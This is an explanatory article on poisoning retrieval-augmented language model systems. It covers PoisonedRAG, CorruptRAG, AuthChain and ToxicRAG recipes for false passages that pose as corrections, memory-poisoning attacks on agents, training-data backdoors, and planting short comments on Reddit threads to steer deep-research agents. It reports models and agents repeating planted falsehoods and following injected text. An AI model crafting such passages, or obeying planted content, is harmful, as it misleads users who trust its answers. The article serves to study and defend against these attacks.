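# When users can edit what a language model reads: bias, hijacked answers and injection through retrieved context

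## How text written by one user reaches another user's answer

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text the system supplies for the current answer, including the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has added. Weights go out of date and lack details such as a particular shop's returns policy, so many deployed systems look up relevant documents when a question arrives and add them to the context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which connected a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

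Lewis and colleagues saw an advantage in storing such a memory as plain text, because people can read and write it. They controlled the collection in their experiments, but in deployed systems the collection, or store, often holds text by people the operator has never met. The person whose text enters the store (the contributor) is then usually not the person whose answer it later shapes (the reader).

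Suppose a retailer's support assistant answers customers using product manuals, internal staff notes and customers' support tickets. In March a customer submits a ticket about a leaking coffee machine. She truthfully mentions, without trying to manipulate the assistant, that the shop took back her previous machine after 90 days. An employee had made an exception for her, as the official limit is 30 days. In June another customer asks whether he can still return his machine, and the assistant retrieves her ticket and tells him he has 90 days.

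### From a ticket to an answer

The March ticket passes through all six stages that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*: outside sources, indexing, retrieval, context assembly, answer generation, and delivery with any later clean-up.

After the customer sends the ticket, the system splits it into short pieces, or chunks, because whole documents are too long and too mixed in subject to match well against a question. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. For every chunk, the system then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. The neural network that produces these lists is trained to give similar numbers to texts on similar subjects. Each chunk can be pictured as a point in space, with chunks about returns in one region and chunks about descaling in another.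 The index is the collection of these points, arranged for fast search.

When the June customer asks his question, the system turns it into an embedding too and looks for the chunks closest to it, which is called similarity search. Lewis and colleagues scored closeness by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question is (0.9, 0.1), the ticket (0.8, 0.3), the returns page of the manual (0.5, 0.6) and the cleaning guide (0.1, 0.9). The ticket scores 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, the returns page 0.51 and the cleaning guide 0.18. The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, which is usually called top-k retrieval. With k = 2, it keeps the ticket and the returns page.

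Nothing in that sum depends on who wrote a chunk or on whether it is true. An operator can add such signals, but similarity alone carries none. It may even favour the ticket, since one customer's complaint is likely to resemble the next customer's question more closely than a manual does. Systems that rank by shared words instead of embeddings have the same blind spot. (Word matching is no relic, either: Lewis and colleagues got their best fact-checking results with it.)

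A model can also receive text that played no part in the match. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a retrieval model whose search compares chunks of 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When a chunk matches, the model also receives the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. A large database offers little protection, because the search goes straight to the closest matches. Borgeaud and colleagues could query a database of 2 trillion tokens in about 10 milliseconds.

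The system next places the chosen chunks in the context. Lewis and colleagues joined each passage to the question. Later systems add labels and headings, but the model still receives the operator's rules, the customer's question and the stranger's ticket as one run of text. It writes its answer from both that text and its weights. On one set of real search questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The model may therefore rely on what it learned in training, or on a better passage, instead of a planted one.

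An assistant's answer can also be saved and retrieved later. If the retailer's system saves the June conversation as a resolved ticket, the 90-day limit appears twice in the system's store, the second time in the assistant's confident wording. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that found a similar effect. A user made a claim in one session, the agent took notes, and the experimenters tested the agent in a new session. The notes sometimes stated the claim more firmly than the user had. When the experimenters edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

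### Who can write to the store

Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the point on the path where the attacker acts. That suits an engineer deciding where to put a filter. For the question of whose words can end up in whose answer, it is more useful to sort stores by who can write to them:

| Store | Who can write to it | Whose answers it can shape |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages, such as wikis, forums and shop reviews | Almost anyone | Anyone whose assistant searches the web |
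| An organisation's shared documents | Staff, and often customers or suppliers through forms and email | Everyone who uses the organisation's assistant |
| Memory shared by several users | Each user, through ordinary use of the system | The other users |
| One person's own memory | That person, plus the authors of whatever the assistant reads and saves on that person's behalf | That person |

Public pages need the least explanation. The operator of the assistant usually does not control them, and so cannot correct them at the source.

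An organisation's documents are less safe than they look. Anyone who can open a ticket can write to the retailer's store, though its staff probably think of it as internal. They are roughly right about the manuals and staff notes, but if one index covers all three collections, text from a ticket goes into the same index as the manuals and notes.

Shared memory, a newer approach, saves records of past interactions and reuses them for other people, so that one user's solved problem helps the next. MemPrompt (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), an early example, could attach one user's stored correction to a similar question from someone else. ShareMem, a current system presented in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), separates reusable experience from personal preferences and shares only the experience. This separation makes sense for privacy but does less for accuracy, because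 a wrong lesson about how to do a task also counts as reusable experience. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), another study of memory for several users, lists conditions for real deployment: consent before a user's experience is shared, and a way for users to inspect and delete what the system has learned from them.

A memory that serves only one person can still contain text written by someone else if the assistant is an agent, a model that works in several steps and uses tools such as search or email. Lin and colleagues cite an attack, eTAMP, in which the attacker only alters a web page that the agent visits during normal work. If the agent saves what it read there, the attacker's text becomes part of the user's private memory.

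### Bias, response hijacking and injection

Three kinds of trouble can follow, and the support assistant can show all of them.

Bias is a systematic tilt across many answers or readers, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the retailer sells two coffee machines that break equally often, but has sold ten times as many of one as of the other. The popular machine has roughly ten times as many complaints in the ticket store, and owners of working machines do not open tickets. When customers ask which machine is more reliable, the assistant retrieves mostly complaints about the popular one and favours the other, even if every ticket is honest.

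In response hijacking, planted text determines the answer in place of the evidence or the operator's instructions. The June answer would be a clear case if someone had filed the 90-day ticket to get the assistant to repeat it. The assistant followed the ticket even though the returns page, with the correct limit, was also in its context. The error happens the same way whether or not anyone planted the text.

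In indirect prompt injection, someone places commands in the material a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. Here the ticket would contain a command to the assistant, for example to direct customers to an outside telephone number. The 90-day ticket instead contains a claim about returns, which the assistant treats as true. If the assistant can also issue refunds, the damage from an injected command may go beyond a wrong answer.

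These categories overlap because injection is a method, while bias and hijacking are results. An injected command can hijack one answer, or bias many by telling the model to always favour a certain brand. A false statement can also have either effect, even if it contains no command.

A tester can spot the wrong returns limit by asking one question, but can detect the tilt against the popular machine only by collecting many answers and counting. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction between deliberate attacks. Some target questions the attacker knows in advance, and their standard example is PoisonedRAG, which plants passages written for chosen questions. Aggregate attacks aim for an overall effect on questions nobody has asked yet. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, which runs to April 2026, 31 cover aggregate attacks, though some of these extract private data rather than change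 answers. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address aggregate attacks, and both protect confidential data, so no defence in the survey is designed mainly to stop a deliberate tilt across future questions.

### Exposure and effect

Text that never reaches the context cannot normally change the answer. Exposure is the event that the system retrieves the text and places it in the context. The chance of harm then splits in two:

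Pr[effect] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[effect given exposure]

Suppose 1,000 customers ask about returning a coffee machine. The system retrieves the 90-day ticket for 60% of them, and the assistant repeats the ticket's claim half the time when it is in the context. The assistant then gives the wrong limit to 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300 customers. If those 1,000 questions are among 100,000 that the assistant handles in the same period, the ticket makes only 0.3% of all its answers wrong, and an operator who checks a random sample could easily miss the problem.

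The formula omits a term for effects that occur without exposure, Pr[no exposure] × Pr[effect given no exposure], so it holds only when that term is zero. The term can be above zero because the assistant might sometimes say "90 days" without being influenced by the ticket. If it does so 5% of the time, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, and 320 of 1,000 customers hear the wrong limit. Since 50 would have heard it if the ticket had never existed, the ticket accounts for 270. An attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is met) can't be corrected in this way unless the experiment also includes a run on the clean store. The term also matters when a summary made from the ticket reaches the context but the ticket itself does not. In that case, it makes sense to count the summary as exposure too.

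The InjecMEM attack plants a record in an agent's memory through a single interaction. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved the record, but in only 35.6% of cases overall. If the two figures describe the same trials, the agent retrieved the record about 46% of the time. The higher figure is more than twice the overall success rate, so using it as the risk to users would overstate the danger.

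Memories add a step at which the text can be lost, because the system has to decide to save it. An exposure of 0.6 might be the product of a 0.8 chance that the system saves the record and a 0.75 chance that it later retrieves the record once saved. Lin and colleagues point to a study of planted "sleeper" instructions that measured the saving and the later use separately, and they warn that readers can infer little about the whole attack from the success rate for the later use alone.

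### Editing a store and poisoning training data

Attackers can also alter a model's weights by getting text into its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how much text this takes. Their poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. At every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

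Poisoning the weights may take little text, but the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it. An edit to a store takes effect as soon as the system has indexed it. Lewis and colleagues showed that changing the store changes the answers. They took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model about them with a Wikipedia index from each date, without retraining it between runs. With the index that matched the year, the model named the right person in 70% of cases for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 holders and 4% for the 2018 holders. The generator had only 400 million parameters. A current model with more knowledge in its weights might be less affected by a stale index on facts as prominent as these, but its weights would hold little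 about a shop's returns policy, so its answers there would still depend largely on the index.

The same property makes repair easier. Borgeaud and colleagues noted that updating a retrieval database costs orders of magnitude less than retraining, and that operators can filter out offending text after the fact. They also warned that the way a system selects documents can add its own bias, which deleting text would not fix. Behaviour trained into a model's weights is harder to remove. When Souly and colleagues took a related backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, and kept training the model on clean text, the effect faded only slowly. "Unlearning" methods try to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. But *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use that term, cites tests across several attacks and model designs in which these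 methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour, even though the testers had specified exactly which samples were poisoned.

Deleting text from a store works only if everything the system derived from it is deleted too. For the March ticket, that includes the June conversation, any summary of common returns questions, and every copy in another index. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent built new skills out of old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it, and that test assumed a perfect record of which skill came from which. Few stores keep such a record. Deletion also doesn't help customers who have already planned around 90 days.

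## False passages that change the answer to a chosen question

The customer with the leaking coffee machine misled later customers by accident. An attacker could choose a question and a wrong answer, then file a similar ticket on purpose. Security researchers use the term knowledge poisoning for adding false or slanted passages to a store of text to change the answers based on it. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to the reader's conversation.

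### The attacker's objective

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote down what such an attacker wants as an optimisation problem, and later studies have kept their version with small changes. Call the store D, the chosen question Q and the wrong answer R. The attacker adds a small set of planted passages, P. The system then searches D ∪ P, the original store plus the planted passages, and E(Q; D ∪ P) stands for the k passages it retrieves. The attacker chooses P to maximise

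Pr[LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ P)) = R],

the probability that the model answers R when it receives the question and those k passages. With several target questions, the attacker maximises the attack success rate across all of them.

For the retailer, Q might be "How long do I have to return a coffee machine?", R might be "90 days" and P might be a single ticket. The attacker can add to D but cannot remove anything from it, so the page with the true limit stays in D and may also reach the context.

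Zou and colleagues considered two levels of attacker knowledge. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't read the store or query the model, and knows nothing about the search system. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the parameters of the network that computes the embeddings, which is plausible when an operator uses a public one.

### Reaching the context and persuading the model

For a planted passage to work, the search must rank it among the top k passages for the question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. These two requirements are in tension, because the text most similar to the question is the question itself, which doesn't contain the false answer.

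PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text. The first helps the passage get retrieved. In the black-box setting it repeats the question's wording, and in the white-box setting an algorithm tunes its words to bring the embedding as close to the question's as possible. The second states the false answer in about 30 words of ordinary prose. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write this second piece, then checked whether a model given only that text as context gave the false answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 tried again. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

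They tested the attack on three public question sets, each with its own store of passages. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into a search engine, and its store has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and its store has 5.2 million passages. MS-MARCO has 8.8 million passages from the web. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each.

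On Natural Questions, the search piece alone always reached the context, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. The claim alone made up about half of the retrieved passages and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Together, the two pieces produced it 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, though, the claim alone succeeded every time, because the search almost always retrieved it. An attacker may not need special matching text if a plain statement of the falsehood already resembles the question.

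The main results are for an earlier generation of models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna. With five planted passages per question and k = 5, the black-box attack succeeded on 88–97% of questions from Natural Questions, 93–99% from HotpotQA and 89–96% from MS-MARCO, depending on the model.

Those figures are less surprising given that the model reads only five passages for each question. Five planted passages make up about 0.0002% of a store of 2,681,468, but on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of the five passages the model read were planted. The planted share of the context was thus 96%, roughly half a million times the planted share of the store. For the same reason, a bigger store gave little extra protection. When Zou and colleagues switched to a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, the success rate on the same questions fell from 97%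 to 95%.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that an experiment of this kind mostly tests whether a model will repeat what its whole context says, and hardly tests how it handles conflicting evidence. The objection is fair, but Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, and those results are more informative than their headline result. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. When they raised the number of retrieved passages to 50 on HotpotQA, so that the five planted ones made up about a tenth of the context, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

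The reported success rates are slightly too high because an automatic check counted any answer that contained the false one. When people read the answers instead, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In one case, GPT-4 had written the planted claim as a story about an alternate universe. The answering model repeated the claim, explained that it was true only in that universe, and then gave the correct answer.

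An operator would struggle to notice this attack from ordinary use. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions. The search retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and no answers changed in the black-box setting.

### One document per question

Five copies of a false claim are easier to spot than one, and some contributors get only one chance to write. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which limits the attacker to one passage per question. Because the model may also read true passages, the attacker mentions the correct answer and dismisses it as outdated. One version of the attack uses a template, and the other uses a language model to make the text more fluent. According to Korn, the template version succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions in the original experiments, and the more fluent version on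 95%.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *One Shot Dominance*. Their method, AuthChain, uses a single document that lays out a chain of supporting evidence and attributes it to an authority. This suits questions that take several steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. If a false document gives only the birthplace, the model is left to find the director's name in the genuine passages, which may lead it to the correct answer. Supplying every step in the false document makes this less likely.

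*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines both ideas by presenting the false answer as a recent correction. The document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly accept the correction. The paper's example question is who played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The document gives Greg Wise as the actor credited in earlier cast lists, then cites newly catalogued studio contracts that supposedly give the role to Hugh Grant.

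Lu and colleagues also ran the older attacks with one document each. The ranges below cover four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Attack, one document per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG (fluent version) | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

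PoisonedRAG, which only states the false answer, is far less effective with one document than with five. The drop is much smaller for the attacks that explain why the true answer is wrong or give evidence for the false one.

The table is weak evidence about large stores, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They indexed only the clean passages linked to their 100 test questions, which for Natural Questions meant 115 to 127 passages instead of 2.7 million. After they added 100 planted documents, almost half the index was false. They also ran each test once, could not guarantee that every attack was tested on the same questions, and used one language model both to write the documents and to judge the results. Results may vary widely between runs. ToxicRAG scored 88% on Natural Questions in the main table, but 71% with the same model in a separate comparison of search models that appears to use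 the same settings. Its lead over the best rival was never more than 11 points, so the order of the top few attacks isn't settled.

MS-MARCO is the most realistic of the three tests, with 9,139 clean passages in the index. On this test, ToxicRAG got a planted document of any kind into the context for only 66% of questions. Assuming the attack never worked without one, it worked in at least 92% of the cases where one was present. PoisonedRAG's documents reached the context for 88% of questions but succeeded in less than half of those cases, close to the rate Zou and colleagues measured for one planted passage among five. ToxicRAG seems to make its documents more persuasive but less likely to reach the context.

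### Which design choices matter

Korn compared four systems built around the same model, GPT-5-mini. The test used 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset for which a search without planted documents found a correct passage. Each question had one planted document in the full store of 2.7 million.

The single-pass system retrieves ten passages and answers in one step. The agent writes its own search queries and can search again. In the debate system, called MADAM-RAG, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue over several rounds, and then another copy writes the answer. The recursive language model receives every passage of every Wikipedia article in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to sort through them.

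Korn tested two kinds of document. One was the fluent version of CorruptRAG, which the search retrieved almost every time. The other was a plainly worded false passage of 80 to 120 words, meant to represent ordinary errors such as an outdated policy or a mistaken wiki entry. It had no wording added to help retrieval and did not attack other sources. The two success columns below cover only questions that the system answered correctly on the clean store and for which it retrieved the planted document.

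| System | Correct on clean store | CorruptRAG succeeds | Plain false passage succeeds | Wrong replies under CorruptRAG, of 921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% | 668 |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% | 270 |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% | 14 |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% | 269 |

The attack success rate varies by almost 58 points between systems, although their accuracy on clean data is nearly the same, apart from the debate system. The last column complicates the ranking. The debate system gave the attacker's answer in 478 cases by Korn's measure, but only 14 of its replies were classed as "incorrect". Evidently the measure counts many replies that offered both answers without choosing. The agent and the recursive system are level in how often they give a plainly wrong answer, but the agent takes 11 seconds per question and the recursive system takes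 80.

It is also unclear why the recursive system resists so well. It may reason better about contradictions, or the false passage may have less effect because it is one among 2,600 instead of one among ten. Korn says the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The debate result is less reliable still, because Korn's reimplementation gave no definite answer to 41% of questions even on the clean store.

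The plainly worded passages show how much damage ordinary mistakes can do. The three systems that search for ten passages at a time retrieved them for about 61.5% of questions. Across all 921 questions, the single-pass system then gave the false answer 52.1% of the time when it had retrieved the passage. Multiplying exposure by effect gives 0.615 × 0.521 = 0.32, close to the measured overall rate of 32.8%. An honest but wrong document thus misled the simplest design on about a third of questions. (Korn did have these passages written with the question in mind, so a real stray error would probably match fewer questions this well.)

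CorruptRAG's overall success rate on the single-pass system was 50.2 points higher than the plain passage's. To find out why, Korn compared the two on questions where the system had retrieved both documents, each in its own run, so that only the wording differed. The gap on those questions was 32.2 points, and Korn attributes the remaining 18.0 to CorruptRAG's better retrieval. For the agent, wording accounted for 30.2 points of the 34.5-point gap. A defence that only makes planted text harder to retrieve would therefore leave most of CorruptRAG's advantage on both systems.

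About 170 of the agent's replies repeated CorruptRAG's phrases about outdated sources, compared with about 227 of the single-pass system's, so repeated searching still looks like an improvement. Korn also worries that repeated searches amplify the attacker's rhetoric, because the phrases appeared in 63% of the agent's wrong answers and 34% of the single-pass system's, but the agent gave far fewer wrong answers.

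Most operators are more likely to adjust settings than to rebuild the system. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three search methods, three values of k, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two models. They then used a regression to estimate the average effect of each setting.

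The choice of model mattered most for attack success. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer 16.9 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and declined to answer 8 points less often. Some of Llama's advantage may therefore be caution, which also leaves users with fewer answers when the store contains no false passages.

Search by embeddings lowered attack success by 7.3 points compared with word matching, and search over a graph of linked documents lowered it by 14.3. These reductions may not carry over to other attacks, because Pereira and colleagues opened every planted passage with the question and repeated its key terms, which makes a passage rank higher in word matching. Adding a clean second copy of the database lowered success by 4.4 points, but poisoning that copy too raised it by 6.2, leaving it slightly higher than with one poisoned database. Chunk size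 and overlap made little difference.

Retrieving more passages can help or hinder an attack. Going from two passages to five raised the chance of exposure by 9.2 points in this study, whereas Zou and colleagues found that attacks weakened as k, the number of passages retrieved, grew beyond five. The rank of the planted passages can explain both results. A planted passage in fourth place reaches the context only when k is at least 4, so a larger k helps the attacker. Once all the planted passages are in the context, further retrieval can only add clean ones, which can weaken the attack. An operator who doesn't know where a planted passage would rank can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

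All of these are averages over results that varied a lot. The benefit of a search method depended heavily on the question set, and this interaction was about as large as the biggest single effects. The direction of an effect may carry over to another store, but the exact number of points probably won't.

### When a real store meets the assumptions

tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026), a blog post for engineers, argues that any system whose users can add tickets, wiki edits or shared notes already has this vulnerability. That is right about write access, which these experiments simply grant. Zou and colleagues suggest Wikipedia editors, people who run websites and company insiders as possible attackers, but they did not test whether a false edit would survive on a live page. The experiments also grant knowledge of the question, and the researchers built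 the test systems themselves, so nothing stood between a planted passage and the index.

The attacker needs to know only the topic of the question and roughly how it will be worded, and customers of the same shop tend to ask the same things. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting the passages, the success rate of the black-box attack fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG also use the accepted answer, which for a returns limit is usually on the shop's website.

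An attacker cannot easily change the answers to many questions at once. Each passage in these studies targets one question, and PoisonedRAG's passages left other answers unchanged, so changing a hundred different answers takes about a hundred passages. An attacker can still do damage by changing the answer to one popular question, for example by inserting a false telephone number or refund limit.

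A company wiki meets the assumptions if many employees can edit it and the assistant indexes new edits before anyone reviews them. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change existing documents, but a wiki editor can replace the correct sentence with a false one, and the assistant may then retrieve nothing that contradicts it. In this respect a wiki is more exposed than the test systems. But most wikis record who made each edit, and an identifiable employee has more to lose than an anonymous web user.

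A ticket system meets these conditions if the operator indexes tickets as customers wrote them and uses that index to answer other customers. A customer who plants a false ticket can also ask the assistant the question, see whether the ticket changed the answer, and file another if it didn't. The attackers in these studies could not do this. If the system indexes only resolved tickets, or only summaries written by staff, the customer's wording may never reach the index, though a careless summary could still include the false claim.

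The risk from an upload folder depends on who besides the uploader gets answers from it. A file that only the uploader's assistant can search puts nobody else at risk, though it could mislead the uploader if it came from someone else. A folder where suppliers put product sheets for the whole sales team closely matches the experiments, and suppliers have a commercial reason to slant the text.

Attacks may also work better on small private document stores than on the benchmarks. Wikipedia often states a fact in several places, while a shop might state its returns limit on a single page. Only one true passage would then contradict a planted ticket, and the model would have learned little in training that could correct it. None of these studies tested such a document store.

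## Public pages that anyone can edit

Anyone can comment on Reddit, a site of discussion forums called subreddits, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. The harder task for an attacker is getting an assistant to retrieve the text. In the experiments with PoisonedRAG and its successors, the researchers knew which question each passage had to target and had built the document store themselves. An assistant that searches the web draws on billions of pages, and an outsider can't know which searches it will run.

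Deep-research agents split a question into parts, run many searches and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these agents are more predictable than they seem, because their varied searches keep returning the same few pages, and the public can write on many of them. The Cornell Tech researchers call the attack that exploits this Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

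### Why the same pages keep coming back

An agent asked how to leave an internet provider might search for the cancellation policy, the telephone number, the exit fee and other customers' experiences. These searches are worded differently, but they all go to an ordinary search engine, which tends to return threads where people have already discussed the problem. The researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* attribute this to the discussion platforms' "detailed explanations and broad topical coverage". For some questions there may be few other sources, since few companies publish frank advice on how to cancel their services.

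Running more searches can make an agent more likely to read a planted comment. Suppose a thread containing one turns up in 10% of the agent's searches on a topic. If the searches were independent, the probability of finding the thread at least once in ten searches would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Searches on one topic overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but each extra search still adds to the risk.

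Zhang and colleagues measured the pattern with 176 questions in 11 topics, including cancelling a contract, finding a restaurant, choosing a dating app and buying cryptocurrency. They picked starting questions on which people seek community advice and where someone could do harm by manipulating the answers. A language model then reworded each question ten times. The results therefore apply to vulnerable topics and are weak evidence about web questions in general.

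They ran the questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Eight platforms that carry user-generated content supplied 16.7% of the addresses Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. In every system, Reddit accounted for more than half of these user-generated addresses, while Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora together made up under 9%.

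A page is useful to an attacker only if it comes up for many questions. For a page u and a set Q of questions on one topic, the recurrence of u is

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) ÷ (number of questions in Q).

A thread that an agent retrieves for 8 of 11 questions scores 0.73. The score measures only how often the agent retrieves the thread, and the agent may retrieve it without using it.

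Zhang and colleagues counted the editable pages that each agent retrieved for at least two questions in the same topic. They found 54 for Co-STORM, 163 for STORM and 40 for OmniThink. Each agent retrieved such pages in at least 10 of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. Of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages, 37 also recurred for STORM, so a single comment on one of them could reach users of both agents.

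The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 for cancelling service with Xfinity, an American internet provider, but only one for weight-loss supplements, where Zhang and colleagues suspect that health authorities' websites fill the results. Some of the difference comes from the test's design, because the Xfinity topic had 33 questions while several others had 11, which gave pages fewer chances to recur.

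### Thirteen words in a search result

The researchers thought it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web, so they built a simulator, GEOSTORM, that sits between the agent and the search engine. The agent searches the real web, and GEOSTORM alters the results only if they include the targeted page, adding the planted text to the end of that page's content before passing it to the agent. For each agent and topic, the target was the editable page that had come up most often in earlier, unaltered runs.

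Every planted text promoted something fictitious, such as a restaurant, a dating app or a service for cancelling contracts, so a report that named the product could hardly have got the name from anywhere else. No report named one without exposure to the planted text. The extra term for effects without exposure, which can inflate an attack success rate, was therefore zero.

In the main test, the agents saw only search snippets, the roughly 25 words that a search engine shows under each link. All three agents normally get no more than this from Reddit, because the site blocks simple downloads. The planted sentence was about 13 words long. In one run, GEOSTORM added a sentence praising an invented Mexican restaurant to the snippet of a thread about food in Austin, Texas. Co-STORM then described the restaurant as highly recommended in its report and cited the thread.

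With one targeted page, Co-STORM retrieved the altered snippet for 60.6% of questions and named the product in 50.6% of those cases:

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307,

or 30.7% of all its reports. The other results break down the same way.

| Test | Agent | Exposure | Mention after exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet, one page | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
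| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Snippet, three pages | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Full thread, three pages | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 38–51% is the share of reports that named the product when one page was targeted and the model had been exposed to the planted text. The abstract wrongly describes it as the share of all reports that cite that text. Across all reports, the attack got the product named 22–37% of the time, which is still a lot for one sentence on one page.

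The snippet test also makes the attack easier than it might be in practice, because GEOSTORM always puts the planted sentence into the snippet, where it makes up about a third of what the agent sees of that page. On the live web, the search engine selects the words to show, and it may leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread entirely. If it selected the planted sentence a quarter of the time, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 8%. The researchers also chose their targets by watching the agents' searches on the test questions, whereas an outsider would have to run similar searches, which might not overlap with the agents'.

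The full-thread test removes the snippet problem. Zhang and colleagues took complete Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from an archive and added around 130 planted words at the end, the least favourable position. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. Agents exposed to it still named the product in 30–53% of reports.

The researchers describe this as close to the snippet result, but they compare three targeted threads with one targeted snippet. Compared with three targeted snippets, the rate after exposure was 9 to 12 points lower for every agent, even though the planted text was ten times longer. So the surrounding discussion dilutes a planted comment, but far less than in proportion to its length.

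### Why agents and topics differ

When the systems retrieved the altered page, Co-STORM cited it every time, STORM in 72.5% of cases, and OmniThink in 60%. Co-STORM runs a conversation between several copies of a model and adds every snippet it retrieves to a shared set of notes, from which it writes the report. STORM questions the material from several perspectives, and some of its simulated experts passed over the planted sentence. OmniThink's rate was lower because it uses embeddings to select only the three most similar pieces of text for each section of the report.

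A report can cite an edited page without naming the product it promotes. In a separate test of text length on the Xfinity topic, about eight planted words were enough for Co-STORM to cite the page every time, but it named the product in only 15% of exposed reports. With about 21 words, it named the product in all of them. OmniThink's rate varied between 25% and 50% with no clear pattern, probably because the selection step determines the outcome before the wording can affect it.

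More exposure doesn't always help the attacker. When GEOSTORM altered every retrieved page from a subreddit or forum, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but OmniThink named the product in only 20% of all reports, slightly less than with one altered page.

Made-up recommendations seem more likely to appear in reports on some topics than on others. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company every time the planted text was in its context, but never named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues guess that one more towing firm fits easily into a discussion of alternatives, while the model treats an unknown coin as suspect. This is plausible, but each topic's result rests on only a handful of reports. On the Xfinity topic, for example, Co-STORM named the product in 41.2% of exposed reports in the main test and 72.2% in the length test, although both tests targeted one page and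 planted about 13 words. Given the number of questions, these percentages appear to be 7 of 17 reports and 13 of 18.

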